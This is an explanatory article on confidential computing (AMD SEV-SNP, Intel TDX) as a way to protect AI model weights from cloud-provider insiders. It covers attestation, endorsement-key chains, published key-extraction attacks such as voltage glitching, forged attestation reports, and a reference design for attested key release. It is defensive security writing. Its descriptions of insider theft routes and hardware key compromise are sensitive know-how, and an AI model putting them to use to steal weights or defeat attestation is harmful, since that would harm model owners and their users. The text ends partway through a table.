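# Confidential computing, extracted endorsement keys and the protection of AI model weights from cloud insiders

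## Model weights on rented machines, and the insiders who could take them

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that hide the contents of a computer's memory from the people and software that run the computer. Cloud companies offer it to customers who want to rent a machine without letting the company's staff read what is on it. AI developers often want to hide the model itself, a file of numbers that costs a great deal to produce but very little to copy. The protection depends on secret keys inside the processor. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) showed that an attacker can extract these keys from genuine AMD server processors by briefly disturbing the supply voltage. How well confidential computing protects a model from a cloud provider's staff therefore depends on which of them want the model and what they can access.

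### What a copy of the weights is worth

A language model turns one text into another through a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Some of the numbers come from the user's input. The rest are the model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the output becomes useful. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

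Training is the most expensive part of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) by the estimates of the time. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the architecture, which is the order and layout of the operations. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

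A developer that serves a model through its own interface can log what people ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. It has none of these controls over a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot recall that copy. As of 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently. Theft is not a concern for models whose weights the developer has published. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because terabytes leaving a system are easier to notice than a page of source code. This is one of RAND's reasons for focusing on protecting the weights.

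### Why the weights sit on other companies' computers

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, relies heavily on rented machines. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider. When it announced a larger agreement with Amazon, Anthropic noted that customers can also buy access to Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The trade site Converge Digest dates that agreement to April 2026 and puts its scale at 5 gigawatts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic owed the three clouds at least $276.2 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Google's share was the largest at $121.3 billion, ahead of Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion.

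Anthropic rents machines from so many companies mostly because it needed capacity quickly. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork took it by surprise in 2026, and it turned to Google, SpaceX and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Some of the newer hosts are small or young. Volta, a cloud startup, had only just launched when it won a six-year, $10 billion contract, reported in August (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Another is Nscale, whose six-year deal for 460 megawatts was reported later that month (Kobie 2026, *Reports*). Anthropic will also rent new American data centres that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

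These contracts give hosts different kinds of access. The owner of a building may never log in to a server inside it, whereas a company that rents out virtual machines controls the software that runs them. But every additional host adds people the developer did not hire who can enter the data halls, repair the machines or administer them.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties involved in running a model. The model owner is usually the organisation that trained it, but can also be a firm that has adapted another organisation's model to its own data. The service provider runs the machines. The user sends in questions or documents and receives the answers. The owner wants to keep the weights and architecture from the other two, the user wants to keep the questions and answers from the other two, and the provider wants to assure the owner and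 the user that it can see none of this. In the design paper's threat model (the attackers and kinds of access a protection is meant to withstand), each party regards the others as potential attackers.

A cloud provider may rent out bare virtual machines, storage and accelerators, on which the model's owner builds its own service. The provider handles more of the software around the model when it sells access to the finished model, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI.

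The weights pass through three states on the way to a user's answer. At rest, they are a file in the provider's storage. The owner encrypts the file beforehand, so a copy is useless without the key, which is kept in a key management service (KMS) that controls who can use it. In transit, the file crosses networks, where ordinary network encryption protects it. Both kinds of encryption have been in use for a long time and work well.

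The third state is use, when the server computes with the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that remain encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was still too immature for the scale and speed of AI services. So the server has to decrypt the weights into its memory and keep them there unencrypted for as long as it serves the model.

The cloud provider's software can traditionally read that memory. One physical server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer, and the provider's hypervisor creates and controls them. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, explains that processors have traditionally sorted software into rings of privilege, with software in a higher ring able to access everything in the rings below. The hypervisor sits above the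 customer's virtual machine, so it can read the customer's memory. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the customer's own system has already decrypted the data in memory. The article says that data can leak through a malicious insider, a bug in the provider's software or a stray crash dump, often without anyone noticing.

Most of the arithmetic in large models happens on accelerators, which are GPUs and similar chips that are physically separate from the main processor and have their own memory. The weights are sent to that memory too, so encrypting the main memory protects them for only the first part of their path. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the protected area to include the accelerator as well.

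### Five insiders

Insiders differ in what they can touch, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

The remote administrator works for the provider and controls the hypervisor over the network. Without memory encryption, this person can read any virtual machine on the server, and can also duplicate it, shut it down or change its security settings through the provider's management interfaces. In a 2016 passage that Buhren and Krachenfels quote, AMD promised that its new technology would protect customers' data even from a data centre administrator "with malicious intentions".

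Technicians have physical access to the server. They replace failed parts, so they have a reason to open the case and carry equipment in and out, but they may have no password to the hypervisor. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes gaining direct physical access to sensitive systems, planting portable devices and defeating physical protections built into hardware.

The chip-owning administrator controls the hypervisor, as the remote administrator does, but also owns a similar processor elsewhere. The administrator can work on that second chip for as long as necessary, with nobody at the data centre watching. This insider is a separate category because Buhren and Krachenfels found that an endorsement key, the chip-specific secret with which a processor signs statements about itself, can be used in attacks on a host that the attacker has never physically touched. Both kinds of insider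 are rogue administrators, members of the provider's staff who abuse legitimate access.

The provider itself may also take the weights, either because its management decides to or because a government compels it. Administrators, technicians and the people who write the provider's management software then work together, and internal controls such as access logs and two-person rules lose most of their value, since the people who would check them are part of the operation. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that AI organisations' weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

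The fifth insider is a researcher or engineer on the model owner's staff who is allowed to handle the weights or change the rules of the KMS. Encrypting a rented server's memory does little to stop this person. Unless the owner trains and finishes the model inside protected hardware, a plain copy exists on the owner's side before the encrypted one reaches the cloud. In *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected the weights to move back into the data centres. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens and thought the weights could not be secure otherwise. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

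An outsider can acquire any of these positions. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the methods, and an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials gains the administrator's powers. The experts RAND spoke to in its 32 interviews, including government specialists, security professionals and AI company staff, often disagreed about exotic attacks, but they generally agreed that the risk from insiders was significant and deserved significant effort.

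### How AMD encrypts a virtual machine's memory

Confidential computing protects data in use by preventing the hypervisor from reading it. The hardware sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read. A TEE that covers a whole virtual machine and encrypts its memory is usually called a confidential virtual machine. AMD introduced its version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016 and has extended it twice.

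To create an SEV virtual machine, the hypervisor has the secure processor set it up. The secure processor is a small separate core inside the AMD chip. It manages the memory keys and has its own memory and AMD-supplied firmware. A hardware random number generator produces a fresh key for each virtual machine, for use with the standard AES cipher. The chip keeps the key in dedicated registers that no software, including the hypervisor, can read directly.

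The encryption happens in the memory controllers, the parts of the processor that all data pass through on their way to and from the memory chips. An engine in each controller encrypts data with the virtual machine's key when the machine writes to memory, and decrypts them when it reads them back. The weights are therefore unencrypted only inside the processor, and a hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it has, so a provider can go on managing its servers much as before.

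A virtual machine cannot keep all its memory private, because it has to exchange data with disks, network cards and accelerators. It marks the pages of memory it uses for this (blocks of four kilobytes) as shared. The virtual machine's own key does not cover shared pages, so the software has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes a later extension, SEV-TIO, which lets a virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to private memory.

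The scheme also leaks a little information by design. Identical data encrypt differently at different addresses, but the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, as AMD acknowledges in its guidance on ciphertext visibility. Someone who watches one address over time can tell when an earlier value has returned, but can't read it.

The first version of SEV did not protect a virtual machine's registers, the small cells inside a processor core that hold the values of the calculation in progress. Each time the virtual machine paused and the hypervisor took over, the register contents were saved where the hypervisor could see them. In 2017 AMD added SEV-ES, for "encrypted state", which encrypts the registers at every such switch.

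The hypervisor could still write to the virtual machine's memory. It could not put chosen data into an encrypted page, but it could replace the page with junk or an older copy of its ciphertext, or silently change which physical memory an address mapped to. Software that works on stale or scrambled data may reveal something it should not. In the white paper that introduced the third generation, SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) conceded that it had designed SEV and SEV-ES on the assumption that the hypervisor might be flawed but was not malicious. It designed SEV-SNP for a malicious hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

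SEV-SNP enforces the rule mainly through a table of page owners, the reverse map table. The table has a 16-byte entry for every four-kilobyte page, so it takes up about 0.4 per cent of the memory it covers. Each entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the secure processor, and at which address inside the virtual machine it should appear. The processor checks the entry before each write and blocks the write if the page belongs to another owner. Software cannot edit the table directly. To give a virtual machine a new page, the hypervisor assigns it with a special instruction, and the virtual machine must then accept it with another instruction that only it can use. If the hypervisor later substitutes a different physical page, the virtual machine has not accepted that page and so cannot use it as private memory.

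Processors with SEV-SNP began to ship in early 2021, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer them in their clouds. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a small slowdown on general benchmarks, about 4 per cent on a standard integer test and 2 per cent on server-side Java. These benchmarks test the main processor, so they don't measure how much protection slows a model that runs mostly on accelerators.

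SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware, the device drivers, the attached devices and all other virtual machines as hostile. It trusts the AMD chip, the secure processor and the software inside the protected machine. This is a real obstacle for a remote administrator, who controls only components that SEV-SNP treats as hostile. It also makes the protection depend heavily on a small trusted core, and Buhren and Krachenfels write that earlier research had already revealed the secure processor to be a single point of failure for the whole technology. AMD does not promise that the provider will keep a virtual machine running, does not hide the pattern of the machine's memory accesses, and treats tampering with the memory bus of a running server as out of scope. A customer cannot see remotely whether the provider has switched the protection on, so the hardware issues an attestation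 report, a signed statement of what software it loaded and on what platform.

### Intel's version

Intel describes a similar design in its white paper on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Each protected virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, gets its own temporary 128-bit AES key, and an engine in the memory path does the encryption. Intel's diagram of trust boundaries lists the platform administrator among the untrusted parties.

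Intel's design differs from AMD's in two ways. Intel attaches a 28-bit check value to each small unit of memory, and the processor shuts the trust domain down if it reads data that fail the check. A random change has about one chance in 268 million of passing. Also, when outside software tries to read a trust domain's memory, the hardware returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext, so the hypervisor cannot study repeated values in the way that AMD's guidance describes.

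Intel also relies on the TDX module, signed software that runs in a reserved mode of the main processor, for much of what AMD gives to the secure processor and the table of page owners. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, counted 34,862 more lines of code in version 1.5 of the module than in version 1.0. Their team at Google, working with Intel, found one flaw that let a malicious hypervisor fully compromise a trust domain and four more that leaked the module's own confidential memory. Intel has repaired all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Before the repair, a remote administrator who knew of the first flaw could have exploited it without physical access to the machine.

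### RAND's five security levels

Most developers and their critics now rate the strength of a defence on the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which has five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system can probably withstand, then lists the measures that experts considered the minimum needed to reach it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand | Some measures that bear on insiders |
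|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded data centres; keys in a KMS; monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive steps; interfaces that make copying hard; an insider threat programme |
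| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, when available; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; supervised access for everyone |

RAND explicitly excludes insiders from SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 includes them, with company employees as the example. The scale sorts attackers by resources and has no separate category for a cloud provider's staff. A technician who steals out of resentment falls under SL3, but the same technician paid by an intelligence service falls under SL4 or SL5. Confidential computing appears only at SL4. A developer can therefore meet the SL3 benchmark, which is supposed to deal with insiders, while the provider's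 hypervisor is still technically able to read the weights in use.

RAND offers the benchmarks as a rough guide, not as a compliance standard. Its experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels but hardly at all about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. It reported overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but said the technology was not yet ready for production.

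Later work has kept RAND's vocabulary. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name and target from RAND's top level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the framework to research know-how, which is harder to contain because a short conversation can give some of it away.

### What developers and hosts have put in writing

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Both base safety requirements, including security, on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Such policies often name the attackers a model should be safe from, but RAND found in 2024 that they did not yet define concrete plans for security measures. RAND proposed its own security levels partly to fill that gap.

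The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is far more specific about insiders and hosts. It assumes an attacker with complete control of every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, gained through a break-in or by an insider. It lists recruiting an employee with KMS access as one way to steal the weights. For models that need SL4 or above, it suggests that even the owner might give up direct access from the start of training. The paper sets out design principles and does not commit Anthropic to building any of this.

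Amazon says that it designed its Nitro servers so that no Amazon operator can reach customers' data, and has written this into its terms of service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that outsiders can hardly check such a claim, and refer to a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group. In February 2026, Swidowski and colleagues set out Google's position that TDX can protect a customer against insider risk, but that the environment becomes trustworthy only after the customer has verified it. A customer may pay someone else to verify the machine, but must still decide whether to trust it.

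## How a server proves what it is running: attestation and endorsement keys

Remote attestation lets a verifier check what a remote server has loaded before trusting it with a secret. For model weights, the verifier is typically the model owner's KMS, and the secret is the key that decrypts the weights. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine, so a dishonest hypervisor could start an altered copy. The verifier therefore relies on an attestation report signed by the hardware, even though the report reaches it through the provider's software.

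### Measuring the software

A measurement is a fingerprint of the software a virtual machine starts with. The secure processor computes it with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. AMD uses SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits long. Changing one bit of the data gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the output.

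The hypervisor hands over the starting memory page by page, and the secure processor updates the measurement with each page. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of slides for AMD, gives a slightly simplified formula:

new measurement = Hash(old measurement, page contents, page description)

The description includes the page's type and its address in the virtual machine, so rearranging the pages changes the result, as editing them does. A model owner with the same starting image can calculate the correct value in advance and use it as the approved measurement. The owner can also sign this value and supply it at launch, and AMD's firmware will then complete the launch only if the measurement matches.

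The measurement covers only the virtual machine's starting image. AMD warns in its 2020 white paper that this image is unencrypted and should contain no secrets, so the weights have to arrive later. The measurement also omits programs that the virtual machine starts later. Confidential AI, a company that runs customers' software in confidential virtual machines, met this problem when it put several packaged programs on one machine. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that all of them would have presented the same attestation, and any of them could have fetched another's secrets. The measured software therefore has to control what runs after it. An approved measurement also identifies a program but does not show that it is free of bugs.

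### One check from start to finish

A virtual machine that has just started on a rented server requests the key to the weights from the KMS. The KMS replies with a nonce, a random number used only once, which ensures that the evidence is new, a property called freshness. An attestation report has no timestamp, so without a nonce somebody could record a good report and present it again after the machine had changed.

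The virtual machine generates a public and a private encryption key. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and sends the result to the secure processor, which can include 64 bytes of the virtual machine's data in the report. The request passes through the hypervisor. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the secure processor places a set of communication keys in each virtual machine's encrypted memory at launch. Both sides number their messages and encrypt them with these keys. The hypervisor can refuse to deliver a message but can't read it, and the recipient will detect any message that the hypervisor alters or repeats.

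The secure processor then fills in the attestation report with the measurement, the 64 bytes, a chip identifier, AMD's firmware versions and the policy the owner set for the virtual machine. It signs the report with its endorsement key, and the virtual machine sends the signed report and its own public key to the KMS.

To check the signature, the KMS needs the public half of the endorsement key and evidence that it belongs to an AMD chip. A certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, provides that evidence. AMD's certificates form a chain of three. The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs a certificate for the AMD SEV Key (ASK), and the ASK signs a certificate for the chip's endorsement key. The KMS needs to trust only the root in advance. Each processor generation has its own root, except that one smaller product line shares another's.

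AMD runs a public server for these certificates. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how a customer sends the server a chip's identifier and firmware versions, and the server generates a certificate on request. The provider may also pass the certificate along, which is safe because any certificate that AMD did not sign fails the check.

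The KMS then verifies each signature from the root down to the report and confirms that the firmware versions in the chip's certificate match those in the report. It recalculates the hash of the nonce and the public key, and compares the measurement with the approved one. It also checks the policy, because a correctly signed report can still describe an unsafe machine. One policy setting permits debugging, and AMD's firmware has a debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory. Another lets a helper virtual machine, the migration agent, move the protected machine to a different server. The agent receives the keys needed for the move, so the KMS must also check the agent's report.

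Finally, the KMS compares the firmware versions with the minimum it accepts. A report contains several versions of the same firmware. The current version is the one running, the committed version is the oldest to which the provider can still roll back, and the reported version determines the signing key. Powell advises customers to ask whether the committed version fixes all the vulnerabilities they care about. But only the reported version is tied to the key, so an attacker who holds the key for an old version can write any committed version into a forged report. A careful verifier therefore applies its minimum to the reported version too.

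If everything matches, the KMS encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so the hypervisor can relay the message but can't decrypt it. Releasing a key only after these checks pass is called attested key release.

AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* explains how to do much of the attestation process with a command-line tool. In its example, the tool runs on the rented machine and chooses the random number there, which is enough for a demonstration. However, a key management service (KMS) running elsewhere would have to choose the number itself to use it to check a report's age.

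### From a valid signature to a genuine chip

A valid signature proves that the signer held the private key matching AMD's certificate and that nobody has changed the report since. The verifier has to assume that the key has never left the chip AMD made it for, that the chip's secure processor runs AMD's own firmware, and that this firmware filled in the report accurately.

The companies' documentation tends to omit this step. AWS tells customers that a matching signature "confirms that the report was generated on genuine AMD hardware". AMD writes that successful verification proves that the 64 bytes came from the virtual machine described in the report. Both statements are true as long as the key has not left the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels, who extracted such keys, concluded that a valid signature does not suffice to prove that a report comes from an authentic AMD system. A report signed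 with a copied key passes the same test, and the verifier cannot tell from the signature that the key was copied.

An attestation report does not contain the server's physical address or its owner's name. A processor in somebody's home and one in a guarded data centre have equally valid certificates.

### The CEK, a key for life

The first two versions of AMD's technology, SEV and SEV-ES, signed with the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The firmware computes this key from a secret that AMD burns into the chip's fuses, which permanently record bits. The same secret always produces the same key.

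This made a leak permanent. AMD could fix the flaw that had exposed a key, but the chip would still compute the same CEK, which AMD could not revoke. Requiring newer firmware didn't help either, because the firmware version was only an entry in a signed statement, and anyone with the key could enter whichever version the customer wanted to see. The customer's only real remedy was to stop accepting that chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how one exploitable old version of the firmware was enough to undermine trust in all later ones. Researchers had already extracted CEKs in this way from first-generation EPYC processors, AMD's server line, before Buhren and Krachenfels began their work.

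AMD's newer processors still contain a CEK, because they still support older kinds of virtual machine.

### The VCEK and its chain of hashes

With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It depends on a secret in the chip and the versions of the firmware, so a firmware update gives the chip a new key. AMD applied a hash function repeatedly so that a chip with old firmware could not compute the keys of newer firmware.

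In a simplified example with five firmware versions, the chip contains a secret, T, at the top of a chain. Hashing T once gives S5, hashing S5 gives S4, and so on down to S1. At start-up, permanent code in the chip hashes T the right number of times and gives the firmware only the value for its own version, so version 3 receives S3. The firmware then derives a signing key, K3, from S3 with another one-way calculation.

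| Firmware version | Times the chip hashes T | Value the firmware receives | Signing keys it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | S1 | K1 |
| 2 | 4 | S2 | K1, K2 |
| 3 | 3 | S3 | K1, K2, K3 |
| 4 | 2 | S4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 |
| 5 | 1 | S5 | K1, K2, K3, K4, K5 |

Version 3 can move down the chain by hashing S3 to get S2, then hashing S2 to get S1. Moving up is infeasible because it would require finding the number that hashes to S3.

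If an attacker learns S2 through a flaw in version 2, they can forge reports for versions 1 and 2. AMD then fixes the flaw in version 3, and the chip starts to sign with K3. Once verifiers raise their minimum to version 3, they reject reports forged with S2, a recovery that the CEK did not allow.

If the attacker learns T, the recovery fails because the attacker can compute all five keys, including those for versions AMD has not yet written. Updating to version 4 or 5 changes the chip's key, but the attacker can compute the new key too. For the same reason, raising the minimum version doesn't help. The scheme therefore depends on T never leaving the permanent start-up code.

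The real chain works the same way but is longer. Buhren and Krachenfels analysed the firmware and found that version numbers run from 0 to 255 and that, for version *v*, the chip applies the SHA-384 hash function 255 − *v* times. A component at version 10 therefore gets a value that has been hashed 245 times. On the third and fourth EPYC generations, the key depends on the versions of the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode (low-level instructions that AMD can update). The chip works through these components in order, and the result for one becomes the start of the chain for the next.

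Because of this order, firmware that steps down to an older version of one component can pick any version, even a higher one, for the components after it. Buhren and Krachenfels did not consider this a vulnerability, because the earlier component has more privileges, and a flaw in its old version could expose the later values anyway. A verifier should still set a minimum version for every component, because a recent microcode version gives little assurance if the report also lists an outdated boot loader.

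AMD allows the downward steps so that a provider can install new firmware before its customers have fetched the new certificates. During this period, the hypervisor can lower the reported version so that the chip keeps signing with the older key.

Shen and Qin extracted the top-level secret from a third-generation EPYC processor using only software. They say AMD has not published how the chip protects that secret. Buhren and Krachenfels had earlier used a voltage glitch to obtain secrets from which they could compute third-generation EPYC keys for every firmware version.

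Certificate expiry and revocation offer little protection after such a leak. Each VCEK certificate expires after seven years, but AMD's server issues a new one on request. AMD also publishes a list of revoked certificates for each product, but lists of this standard type identify certificates by serial number. Every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, so an entry could not single out one compromised chip.

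### The VLEK, a key for a whole provider

A cloud provider can replace the VCEK with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which it loads into its processors. AMD keeps the seed for this key on its own server, with a separate seed for each provider and processor generation. When the provider requests a VLEK for a particular chip, AMD's server computes its value for the requested firmware version and encrypts it with a transport key that only that chip can derive. The provider's staff load the encrypted package without seeing its contents.

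From then on, the chip can sign reports with either key, unless the hypervisor restricts a virtual machine to the VLEK. AWS uses the VLEK on hosts shared by several customers and the VCEK on hosts dedicated to one customer. Verifying a report is nearly the same with either key. A different intermediate key signs the VLEK's certificate, but both certificate chains end at the same AMD root.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) replaces the chip identifier used in VCEK certificates with an identifier for the provider. A customer can therefore see which company AMD issued the key to, which a VCEK certificate cannot show. But all of a provider's chips of the same generation and firmware version share one VLEK, so a copy taken from any of them could sign for all of them, whereas a leaked VCEK belongs to a single chip.

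### Intel's chain

Intel divides the work among more keys. When a trust domain asks for attestation, the processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs a version that other machines can verify, called a quote. The quoting enclave runs in its own TEE and signs with an attestation key it generated itself.

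To let a remote verifier trust the attestation key, another protected Intel program signs it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which the processor derives from its secrets and the security versions of its firmware. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, so the verifier can follow a chain from Intel's root to the PCK, then to the attestation key, and finally to the quote. Intel also publishes signed data on which versions are up to date.

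| Key | What it is specific to | Changes with a security update? | Source of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEK | One AMD chip | No | Secret in the chip's fuses |
| VCEK | One AMD chip and its firmware versions | Yes | Secret in the chip's fuses |
| VLEK | One provider, processor generation and set of firmware versions | Yes | Seed on AMD's server |
| PCK | One Intel processor or platform and its security versions | Yes | Secrets in the processor or platform |

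Intel's PCK is the closest equivalent of AMD's VCEK. It doesn't sign quotes directly, but an attacker with a copy could vouch for an attestation key made outside any Intel processor. As with AMD, the verifier has to infer that the key is still inside a genuine machine.

### Attestation and memory encryption can fail separately

An AMD server encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a random key that is mathematically unrelated to the server's endorsement keys, the CEK and VCEK. Someone who steals an endorsement key and then copies the memory of a virtual machine on an intact server therefore gets only ciphertext.

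The thief can instead deceive whoever is about to send a secret, by using a forged report to pass off a machine with no memory encryption as a protected one. A KMS that relies on the report will send that machine the key to the weights. The weights are then exposed there, even though the encryption on genuine servers still works. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that a forged report can also endanger a virtual machine that is already running, if it causes the owner's software to accept a malicious migration agent.

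The opposite failure is also possible. Buhren and Krachenfels showed that altered firmware on the secure processor could decrypt a virtual machine's memory while its attestation reports still passed verification. The measurement covers the virtual machine's starting software, which the attacker had not changed, so a correct measurement gave the misleading impression that the chip was secure.

The two protections do share a secret in one optional use. A virtual machine can request a key derived from the VCEK from the secure processor, for example to encrypt files that only the same chip should be able to open later. AMD presented this in 2020 as a way to get keys that no malicious party or other device could derive. If the VCEK leaks, however, an attacker could decrypt model weights stored this way, even if no verifier ever accepts a forged report.

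## Proposals for serving and storing model weights under confidential computing

In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for running a model on a provider's machine without exposing the weights to the provider. It relies on attested key release, in which the KMS releases the key only to a machine whose attestation report passes the check. The design covers serving a finished model to users but not training or backups, although the two companies warn that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat the protection.

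### From an encrypted file to a running model

The owner encrypts the weights and the architecture before uploading them, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the large file, and a second key, which never leaves the key management service (KMS), encrypts the data key. The owner can then keep the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together in ordinary cloud storage. To read the weights, anyone must first get the KMS to decrypt the data key, so access depends on the KMS's rules about who may request decryption.

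The provider's server runs two programs. The first is a loader inside the TEE that fetches a model, decrypts it and runs it. The second, which the provider runs outside the TEE, starts the loader and carries all its messages to and from storage, the KMS and the users, because the loader has no other outside connection.

The loader is unencrypted, so the provider's staff can copy and reverse-engineer it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want it to contain no secrets and to work with any model architecture. One loader can then serve many models and rarely needs to change, so the model owner has fewer measurements to approve.

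The loader copies the encrypted weights into the TEE. The KMS checks the loader's attestation report, decrypts the data key and sends it to the loader, which then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The provider can decrypt users' questions and pass them to the loader, which lets the provider read the conversations, or users can encrypt their questions so that only the TEE can read them. An owner can protect the weights in both cases.

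The owner also has to withdraw approval from old loaders. If somebody finds a flaw in one version and the KMS still accepts that version's measurement, an attacker can run it and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The attack works even when the hardware functions correctly and the attestation report is accurate.

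The two companies list theft of an attestation signing key among the hardware's risks, and their design requires the service provider to guarantee that the key has not leaked. This is an odd requirement, because the owner distrusts the provider and, on AMD's servers, AMD rather than the provider puts the secret into the chip.

### Code that every party can check

The loader handles the unencrypted weights, so a loader could send them out over its network connection and still pass every attestation check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the loader's source code. The owner and the provider can own the code jointly so that both can inspect it, and they can publish it so that users can too.

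Reading the source code is not enough, because the program that runs is a compiled version of it. An intruder on the build machine, or the company doing the build, could add code during compilation. If the provider builds the loader, the owner can't rule out a hidden function that reveals the weights, and if the owner builds it, the provider and the users can't rule out one that reveals the conversations.

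The main remedy is a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. One party builds the loader and publishes it. The others build their own copies only to compare them with the published file. This works only if every stage is reproducible, including packaging the compiled program for the TEE. Where that is impossible, the two companies suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source code, or adopting a third party's program that others have already examined.

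These checks guard against a programmer at either company slipping malicious code into the loader, which memory encryption does not prevent. They are hard to do thoroughly because the protected machine may also contain a Linux kernel, a language interpreter and libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The two companies advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs. The build tools need checking too. The companies cite a 2016 conference talk on Intel's older SGX enclaves, which showed that build tools were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

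### Three places for the key management service

The location of the KMS determines who can decrypt the weights without attacking the hardware.

The first option is the cloud provider's own KMS, in an account that belongs to the model owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it the most convenient, partly because some of these services have built-in support for releasing keys only to a TEE. But the two companies conclude that the provider, which has physical and network access to the KMS, could bypass the key-release rules and decrypt the weights. The provider also has the encrypted file, so it would not need to read the TEE's memory. A lone hypervisor administrator may still be unable to do this if the provider puts other people in charge of the KMS, but the owner can hardly check how the provider divides these jobs. An intruder who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account can also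 change the rules and gain access.

The second option is for the owner to run the KMS on its own machine, in its own building or with another provider. This prevents the host's staff from changing the KMS's rules, but the owner's staff still can, and anyone with permission to edit the rules can in effect decrypt the weights. The owner also has to do the difficult engineering work of building a secure KMS, protecting the connection over an outside network and checking attestation reports correctly, a task the two companies say has its own pitfalls.

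In the third option, the KMS runs inside the TEE next to the loader. It generates the key there, and the key never leaves, so no administrator at either company has it or can obtain it by changing a rule. But some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own. On those, the KMS can keep the key in encrypted memory, but then the machine has to run continuously, and the owner needs a way to recover if it stops.

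| Place for the KMS | Who can still decrypt the weights |
|---|---|
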